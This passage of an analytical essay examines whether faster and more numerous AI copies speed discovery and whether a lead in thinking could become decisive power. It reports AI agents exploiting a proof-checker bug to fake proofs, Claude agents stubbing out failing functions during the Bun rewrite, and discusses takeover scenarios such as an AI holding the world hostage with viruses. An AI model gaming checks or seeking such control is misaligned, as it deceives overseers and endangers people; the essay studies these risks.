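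These ceilings also apply to a single project from start to finish, but a field can improve without finishing any one project sooner. Choosing better projects can matter more than thinking faster. If nine out of ten drugs failed in trials, someone who could pick the successful ones in advance would get ten times as many working drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before.

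### A simulation of choosing what to test

Luuk's paper includes a simulation of this kind of choice. In its harder scenarios there are 100 real hypotheses and 900 duds. Confirming a real hypothesis can raise the searcher's capability and open up other hypotheses that depended on it. The searcher starts with 10% of the real hypotheses confirmed and tests the remaining hypotheses one at a time. Every test takes a fixed time, no matter who runs it.

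Intelligence in this model is a score between 0 and 1, written β. It is the probability that the searcher picks the most useful hypothesis available. Otherwise the searcher picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would help, the chance that the next pick helps is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

A better searcher's speed-up over a worse one is the ratio of their chances of success. Suppose a superintelligent searcher has a score of 0.9 and an ordinary one has a score of 0.1. When half the hypotheses would help, the better searcher is only 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary one often succeeds by luck. When one in twenty would help, it is 6.2 times as fast. As *r*, the share of hypotheses that would help, approaches zero, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 9, the ratio of the scores.

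The algebra behind this bound is sound, but its value depends on the score assigned to the ordinary searcher. Since no score can exceed 1, a scientist who scores 0.1 can fall at most tenfold behind, and one who scores 0.01 at most a hundredfold. Luuk doesn't measure any scientist's score. He also tried a searcher with a score of 0.009, and in the physical scenario the superintelligent searcher was 55 times as fast.

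The table gives the average time each searcher took to make every gain it could find, over 100 runs.

| Scenario | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) | Superintelligent compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times as fast |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
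| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Luuk's simulation assumed that each physical test takes 100 units of time and each digital test takes 1. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one, which Luuk presents as a hard floor on progress. Both totals amount to about nine tests, so the gap comes almost entirely from the assumed test times. The simulation therefore gives no independent evidence that real experiments are a hundred times slower.

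The searchers in Luuk's model also spend no time thinking, so the model can compare good choices with bad ones but can't show what faster thinking would add. It does illustrate how much waiting could remain even when thinking takes no time.

### Waiting for permission

In the scenarios with approvals, ten hypotheses that many others depended on took longer to test. The delay was 20 times the normal test time in the digital scenario and five times in the physical one. Digital approvals slowed the superintelligent searcher by a factor of 4.9 and the ordinary one by a factor of 1.6. Luuk concludes that approvals disproportionately restrain superintelligent agents.

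Approvals slowed the superintelligent searcher more in percentage terms, but they added 41 units of time to its search and 56 to the ordinary searcher's. The percentage was larger because the superintelligent searcher had so little other work to do, as Amdahl's law predicts. Approvals narrowed the relative gap between the two searchers, but the superintelligent one still finished far ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of such a delay from the COVID-19 pandemic. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. One possible reason is that they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days beforehand. The vaccine's developers could not have shortened the notice period by thinking faster, although the regulators could have changed the rule.

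### Fewer and better experiments

The simulation runs its tests one at a time, whereas real laboratories often run several at once. If all nine of the perfect chooser's physical tests could run in parallel, they would take 100 units of time instead of about 900. Some of them have to wait, because certain hypotheses become testable only after others have been confirmed. Luuk replies that parallel testing gets more tests done but doesn't shorten any one of them, and that it requires more resources and permissions. This reply is good for a five-year trial with a five-year outcome, but weaker for a project made up of many short, independent tests.

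Parallel testing would also reduce the advantage of intelligence, because a searcher who could test all 1,000 hypotheses at once wouldn't need to choose well among them.

A better thinker might shorten the wait by redesigning the experiment. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer experimenter could number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten pools, one for each digit. Each pool gets a drop of every sample whose number has a 1 in that digit. The ten results, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, give the contaminated sample's number in binary. All ten tests can run at the same time, so the experimenter waits for one round of testing instead of about 500.

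Luuk's score doesn't capture this kind of intelligence, because it only rates choices from a fixed list, and each test in his model settles one hypothesis with a yes or no. An experiment that settled several hypotheses at once could beat even his perfect chooser. His bound therefore doesn't cover richer experiments, though he argues that it does because they would save only a constant factor. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out, though somebody would have to build and check the instruments first.

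MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make such savings on a large scale. If experiments were the bottleneck, they argue, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analyzing the results. AI could also look for overlooked findings in old data and replace some physical experiments with simulations. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures. They estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one.

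However, AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already worked out in the laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that experiments can reveal details important for drug design that its predictions leave out. Other predictions can only be confirmed by experiment. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Better planning might have allowed them to detect it sooner, but they would still have needed a collider.

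### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate how much the need for experiments, computing power and people would slow discovery. They think it more likely than not that AI could produce in ten years the technological progress that would otherwise take a hundred, with the ten years starting soon after AI's total research effort matches that of people.

Their calculation uses a standard formula from the economics of growth:

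g = α · S^0.75 · A^−2.4

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so twice the effort gives less than twice the progress. The exponent −2.4 reflects evidence that each advance takes more effort than the last. Research effort has grown roughly 4% a year. At that rate, technology grows 1.25% a year and reaches about 3.5 times its starting level in a century.

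For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21-fold, because some of the work is duplicated. Effort must then grow 40% a year to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is roughly 600-fold.

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten years. To allow for experiments and equipment, they ask for ten times more effort than their model requires and round the total up to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. They also accept that there might be fixed lags of a few years before the extra research has any effect, which would delay the decade of rapid progress but wouldn't prevent it.

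Whether the tenfold allowance is enough depends on how well thinking can substitute for other research inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the allowance with a formula in which research effort is thinking to the power 0.7 times physical work and equipment to the power 0.3. The 0.7 comes from labor's share of research spending. In this formula, extra thinking always helps, even if no new laboratories are built. Amdahl's law, with the same 70%, gives a very different answer. The table compares the speed-up in progress under each, before ideas start getting harder to find.

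| Thinking multiplied by | Speed-up if thinking can replace equipment (their formula) | Speed-up if it can't (Amdahl's law) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 38 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 million | 4,700 times | 3.3 times |

The two agree fairly well for small increases but differ more than a thousandfold for the largest. Past research can't easily settle which is closer to the truth, because nobody has multiplied thinking by a million while leaving the laboratories as they were. Pooled tests and AlphaFold suggest that thinking can replace much laboratory work, though a trial that has to follow patients for five years suggests that it can't replace all of it.

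MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher model in which useful tasks for extra researchers gradually run out. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase raises growth to nearly 20% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% they assume for today. They concede that under this model the case "no longer seems clear", especially since the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

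They also argue that because overall progress is an average, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could amount to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This may be a correct way to measure the total, but a patient waiting for a drug gains little from a century of progress in mathematics. They note, too, that a field whose productivity soars can shrink as a share of the economy, which would reduce its weight in the average.

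### AI research as a test case

AI research should be one of the easier fields to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. The chips running the AI researchers also can't be used for their experiments.

*When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. Despite this automation, the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

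These figures are compatible. If writing code were all of AI research, and Claude did 80% of it instantly, the work would go five times as fast. The lack of even a twofold gain suggests that much of the time goes elsewhere, or that checking Claude's code takes up some of the time saved. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real figure could be higher, but twofold would still be a lot to expect.

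A larger question is whether the gains are strong enough to build on one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models two ways that better algorithms affect later discoveries. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually making it harder, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. Each effect can be expressed as the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the two percentages add up to more than 1, progress speeds up by itself, even with the same staff and chips. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough, but 0.5 and 0.3 would not.

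Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with the fourfold gain required.

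They call this a rough calculation, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. AI research can still be speeding up below the threshold, because companies keep adding chips and people, and the threshold only applies to growth without those additions. A year earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave about even odds that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress.

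Cunningham and colleagues name several shortages that could weaken the loop even if it did cross the threshold:

- People, if AI can't do some parts of research, such as judging which ideas are promising.
- Chips for experiments, if better ideas are of little use without more tests.
- Chips for running the AI researchers themselves.
- Data and computing power for training the next model.

A shortage of one input matters less if more of another can make up for it. So far, progress in algorithms has always gone along with growth in computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing. Growth in computing power could slow for lack of electricity or money. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching such limits.

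### The time around the loop

Each round of improvement also takes time, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the *generation time* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that it matters more than most earlier models imply. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. The faster improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve as well.

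In models like Solomonoff's, improvement is usually continuous, but Ord models it as a series of steps. He proves that in that case, however much each step adds, capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time.

Suppose, as Solomonoff did, that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because chips take time to make. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that the speed doubles only every three months and never becomes infinite.

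That is still a sixteenfold increase every year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the mathematical infinity but allows extremely fast growth. Ord thinks AI progress might go through four phases: steady growth at the pace of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the loop, steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. This would be useful because people can't tell from rising growth rates alone whether the loop is still getting shorter or is close to its minimum.

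### Other things that could slow AI progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow AI progress beyond human level, along with possible remedies. The last column below is a judgement about whether faster thinking would help.

| Friction | Possible remedies | Would faster thinking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations, data that AI generates, learning by interaction | Yes, where a computer can check the results |
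| Too little money, energy or hardware | Income from AI, more efficient systems | Partly, through better designs |
| Limits of today's neural networks | New kinds of AI | Yes, if the obstacle is a missing idea |
| Research getting harder | More, and more capable, AI researchers | Yes for the thinking, less for larger experiments |
| Reliance on concepts that people formed | Groups of AIs, learning directly from the world | Only as fast as new observations arrive |
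| No fast, reliable test of superhuman ability | Tests that AI creates, AI help for human reviewers | Partly, but faster systems also find loopholes sooner |
| Deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash | Economic and military competition works against it | No |

They think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes many years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it took the chips from other work. They add that this applies only to the thinking, since the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

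Energy and hardware are harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or an advanced factory takes one to three years, not counting permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, so faster construction is possible, but ten months is still over forty years of subjective time for an AI running at fifty times human speed.

The difficulty of testing AI may be the most persistent of the seven, because faster thinking both eases and worsens it. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but had no way to stop the cheating. Faster agents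 would have produced false proofs sooner, but people would still have needed just as long to find the bug.

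## Whether more copies produce more discovery

An operator can add copies of an AI within hours, and the copies can divide the thinking among themselves, but they can't shorten a five-year trial. How much they would add to discovery depends on how many there could be and how much of their work would be new.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky made a widely cited estimate in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog. He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer will therefore have enough hardware to run a great many copies. The arithmetic has four steps:

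1. Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.
4. The computing that trained the AI could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each.

That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

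He adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. Hardware powerful enough to finish the training in 100 days could run over a billion copies at once.

By late 2025, researchers could redo the calculation using real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this equals depends on how many tokens a day's work takes.

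| How to measure a day's work | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's usage on tasks that take people an hour, times eight | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |

Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. A third method divides OpenAI's computing by that of a human brain and gives about 100,000. These figures apply only to tasks the AI can already do. OpenAI was using about 44% of its computing to serve models. If it had stopped all training and experiments, as in Karnofsky's argument, and used that computing to serve models too, the central estimate would be about 16 million.

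Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text all of Nvidia's newest chips worldwide could produce with a large open model. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The last column below converts the estimates into workers, using GPT-5's 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday.

| Input per request | Output tokens a second | Digital workers |
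|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

Agents on long jobs have to keep a lot of text in context, so the lower rows are more realistic for research. *Compute as People*, by the blogger Milkweed, separately estimates 8 million AI workers worldwide against a billion human knowledge workers, which falls within the bottom row. Present hardware would therefore support a very large research staff, but one that is small compared with the world's workforce.

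Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At GPT-5's price, a billion dollars would buy 50,000 to 500,000 person-years of the work it can do.

Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate about tenfold a year when they include more efficient algorithms. If that growth lasted ten years, operators could run ten billion AI instances for every one running today. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

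The number of agents actually doing research is much smaller. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. That is three times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted at the leading AI laboratories in 2025. But an agent here is a running program, which may do more or less work than one person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of the AI research Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

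### Why operators get copies more easily than speed

To produce the next token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users at once. In Epoch AI's idealized example of a 72-chip rack, a single user would get about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users, each would get about 770, and the rack would produce nearly 670,000 in total. Total output rises about 580-fold, while each user's stream slows by only a third. Real racks are less efficient, but extra copies need little extra hardware for the same reason.

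Running many copies at moderate speed uses chips more economically, but research benefits more from faster copies, because multiple copies can duplicate one another's work.

### Duplicated work

Economists often assume that research output is proportional to L^λ, where *L* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is lower the more they duplicate one another's work. At λ = 1, they duplicate nothing, so doubling their number doubles the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse used λ = 0.75 in their estimate of a century's progress in a decade.

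| Factor | Output from that many times the researchers, λ = 0.5 | Same, λ = 0.75 | Output from the same researchers at that many times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The last column assumes that the researchers never have to wait. If they all think *s* times as fast, they do *s* years of work in one year, with the same amount of duplication as before, so output is *s* × L^λ. A fast researcher also finishes one project before choosing the next, so it can use what it has learned. A hundred copies that start together can't learn from one another's results until the first results come in.

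If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of them. Identical copies with identical instructions might do far worse, since they could all pick the same idea. A coordinator who assigned each one a different idea would cover all 100. OpenAI's staff did something like this when they divided the Navier–Stokes work among groups of agents.

λ could therefore be higher or lower for AI than for people. When a field expands, it may have to hire less able people and spend years training them, whereas a new copy is immediately as able as the original. Copies can also share notes quickly, but they think more alike than any group of people does.

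Whether an operator should buy speed or copies depends on λ. If the fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token, the same budget pays for a fifth as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast. Switching to fast mode would then cut research output by a quarter at λ = 0.75 and raise it by 12% at λ = 0.5. The two options produce equal output when λ is about 0.57.

Faster researchers would still run out of easy ideas, and would do so sooner. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers working on it. For the American economy as a whole, this ratio fell by about 5% a year, so it halved roughly every 13 years. The country had to keep adding researchers to maintain its rate of growth.

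Some of that decline may be due to duplication. The number of researchers needed to keep chips improving has risen 18-fold since the 1970s. At λ = 0.75, duplication would account for a factor of about 2 in that rise, and ideas becoming harder to find would account for the remaining factor of nearly 9.

AI companies also report much smaller gains for research than for code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

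It is also uncertain how much AI progress as a whole would speed up if staff worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if the staff's labor went about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implies a figure closer to forty. By Amdahl's law, the first figure means that about 63% of the work speeds up and the second that about 51% does, so the two estimates differ less on this share than on the labor speedup required.

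### Shared mistakes

Averaging many people's estimates works well because their errors partly cancel out. The errors of identical copies of an AI cancel out less because the copies share the same parameters and training data.

Suppose each of *k* copies makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the average is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

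[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand copies only halve the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 29%. The table gives the number of independent estimators that would match the copies' accuracy.

| Correlation ρ | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
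| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The value of ρ varies by task. An operator can lower it by giving copies different instructions or mixing models from different companies, though those models may have learned from much of the same text.

When a computer can check the answers, only one copy has to succeed, so averaging is the wrong model. If each copy has an independent one-in-three chance of finding a proof, ten copies have a 98% chance that at least one will. As with averaging, though, extra copies don't help when they all have the same blind spot. In Epoch's test on Erdős problems, extra copies of GPT-6 Astra would have helped with the three problems it solved on only some attempts. They would have been unnecessary for the two it solved every time and probably of little use for the many it never solved.

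### One agent or many for the same money

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a fair test gives both the same token budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of task, model and team, using the same tools and token budgets.

Teams of agents with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on a test of financial analysis, which they could divide into separate questions. On a planning test, where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Messages between agents use up tokens that a single agent could spend on the problem. Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, without checking one another, and about fourfold when they had a coordinator.

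Teams also helped less, or made results worse, on tasks where a single agent could already score above about 45%. If that pattern holds, teams would help less on today's tasks as models improve, although they might still help on harder ones.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project was meant to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents took 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, and cost roughly $18,000. This is good evidence that a group of agents can do this kind of research. But Anthropic compared the group with people, not with one agent on the same budget, so the result doesn't show how much the extra copies added.

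The Navier–Stokes effort is a better argument for copies. A single agent writing at GPT-6 Astra's published speed would have needed nearly 90 years to produce all 130 billion tokens. It might have needed fewer tokens, since it wouldn't have repeated other agents' work, but even a hundredth as many would have taken it most of a year rather than 88 hours.

### A task that divides well

The best-documented large job by a group of agents is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun's developers had written most of it in Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of it into Rust in 11 days. He ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and was the only engineer supervising them.

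The work was easy to divide because the old code already specified what each of the 1,448 files had to do. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. He then had the agents analyze how each piece of data used memory, and tried the method on three files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. Next, the agents worked through a list of about 16,000 compiler errors, which split the remaining work into small jobs. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, didn't depend on which language Bun was written in, so they could confirm that the new version behaved like the old one.

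Even so, the agents interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent set aside uncommitted changes in the shared files, another restored them and a third erased them. Giving every agent its own copy of the files would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands they had used and divided the agents among four copies. At another stage, when functions didn't compile, the agents replaced them with empty ones, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

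The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so by his estimate the agents did the work of roughly a hundred engineers while they ran. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and no human team did the same job for comparison. But his estimate fits Epoch's range, near the bottom. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 900,000 for each of the roughly 750 workdays in three engineer-years.

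If all 64 agents had run the whole time, each would have averaged only 11 tokens a second, far below what such models can produce. They had to wait for other things, including the disk, which a single slow search could freeze for minutes, and more copies would not have shortened these waits.

The new version had 19 known bugs that the old one didn't, even though two copies of Claude had reviewed every change before the agents committed it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A second copy could easily make the same mistake as the first, and the tests missed these cases too. Nineteen bugs is still few for a million lines of new code, and the developers have fixed them all.

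There are other examples besides Bun. Anthropic reports that its developers, working individually, moved ten code packages to new languages within a month. But none of this work required a new explanation of anything. These projects are strong evidence that many copies can finish a well-specified job quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would multiply discoveries, because in research somebody first has to work out what the jobs are.

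Supervision may also limit how many copies are useful. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for closer automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person, according to Mint. If people also had to judge the value of every result, they would fall behind long before a shortage of chips limited the number of copies.

### Who pays for a copy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that nobody could effectively punish a robot that can copy itself. Deutsch replied that an AGI would have to share its hardware and other possessions with any copy it made. This is a good reply to Dennett's suggestion, because an AGI that owned one computer would have only half of it left after making a copy.

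But the argument that copies would give AI a lead doesn't depend on AGIs paying for the copies. A company with spare chips loses little by running more copies, and it keeps what they earn. Karnofsky expects people to create huge numbers of AIs simply because it is profitable. By Epoch's estimates for GPT-5, a copy that can do an engineer's task costs at most a fifth as much as the engineer.

If AGIs had the full human rights Deutsch wants for them, a company couldn't simply keep a copy's earnings or switch it off when the work ran out, so it would have much less reason to run millions of copies. His objection therefore has more force if the law treats AGIs as people than as property.

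Spare chips may also become scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and expects a shortage soon if this continues. In a shortage, each new copy would take chips from some other use. This would raise the price of running a copy and affect who could afford one, but it wouldn't reduce the number of copies the chips can run.

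## Whether a lead in thinking becomes a lead in power

A developer with a fast AI and enough chips to copy it can do far more thinking than its rivals, but only until they build something as good. If the developer is four months ahead and its AI runs at fifty times human speed, the AI has 200 months of subjective time, or about 17 years, before the rivals catch up.

That is its lead over people without AI. Rivals would have their own AI, and if it ran at thirty times human speed, as the company's model in AI 2027 does in March 2027, it would do ten years of thinking in the same four months. The leader would then be less than seven years ahead. Experiments would also take as long as ever, however fast the AI was.

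| Speed of the leader's AI | Subjective time in four months | Month-long experiments it can run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times human speed (roughly GPT-6 Astra, by AI 2027's measure) | 1 year 4 months | 4 |
| 50 times | 17 years | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 333 years | 4 |

Whether the 17 years bring any power depends partly on secrecy. If the leader publishes its discoveries, or sells products that reveal them, rivals benefit without doing the thinking. The problems must also be ones that thought alone can solve, such as finding flaws in software. And the leader needs a way to act on the answers before the four months are up. A design for a better chip is of little use without a factory to make it. Even if the leader began building a factory on the first day and finished in ten months, as Tesla did in Shanghai, rivals would have equally good AI six months before it opened.

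### Bostrom's case and the replies

Bostrom thinks one project could nonetheless gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katja Grace sets out his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another reading-group guide to his book. In the historical cases he considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which would be more than enough if the rise to superintelligence took only days. A rival that began its rise before the leader finished might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress would be fastest towards the end.

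He also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such a lead to set up a *singleton*, a single decision-maker powerful enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Conspirators have to worry about betrayal. Few governments would accept a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might.

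In a reply included in the guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them, because the rest of the world does more research than the group can. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely. AI budgets have grown greatly since then, and a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size.

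One commenter objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, since it could overpower the main armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that this works only if the AI is better at theft than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets. He conceded that an AI might do well in all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

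Grace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many organizations ran copies of it for their own purposes. A company that sells access to its best model helps bring this about. It could instead keep the model secret and hope to take over, but she points out that the inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to try that with writing.

The 2018 forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for a rapid rise assume their conclusion. For example, Bostrom suggests that an AI might improve suddenly by reading a vast amount of text. The essay replies that an AI's reading speed doesn't show how long people will take to build one that can learn so much from text. Even a superintelligence would still need experiments, energy, factories, permits and staff, which could take years or decades to put in place.

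In the comments, one reader imagined self-replicating machines that double in number every 100 seconds and build a million nuclear missiles in two hours, using uranium from the sea. By another reader's figures for the uranium in seawater, the machines would have to extract it from about half the water in the Mediterranean. The first reader then suggested that an AI could hold the world hostage with lethal viruses instead. This threat would need far less material, so it is a better answer to the essay than the missiles.

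The essay makes a good case against a takeover within days, but it assumes that the AI starts with almost nothing. AI companies have since built huge data centers and signed up hundreds of millions of users, so an AI that gained control of one of these companies would already have much of what the essay says it would need to build.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a much longer lead than four months in nuclear weapons. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test its first until August 1949. An AI running at fifty times human speed would get 200 years of thinking done in those four years. The bomb was also an abrupt advance, and Christiano, in a passage quoted under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, calls nuclear weapons probably the best exception to the rule that worse versions of a technology come first. Yet the American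 monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin.

The monopoly might have brought dominance if the United States had used it differently. A commenter on Grace's guide thinks the country could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was still disrupted. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The second view seems more plausible for 1945, when the United States had very few bombs. American leaders chose not to try to gain dominance this way, but Bostrom's argument is partly about an AI that would try to use its lead to gain dominance.

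The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that secrecy may not protect a lead. Spies passed the design of an American bomb to the Soviet Union, which closely copied it for its first test. The Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, but someone who steals an AI model needs only the files and enough chips to run it.

### The conquistadors

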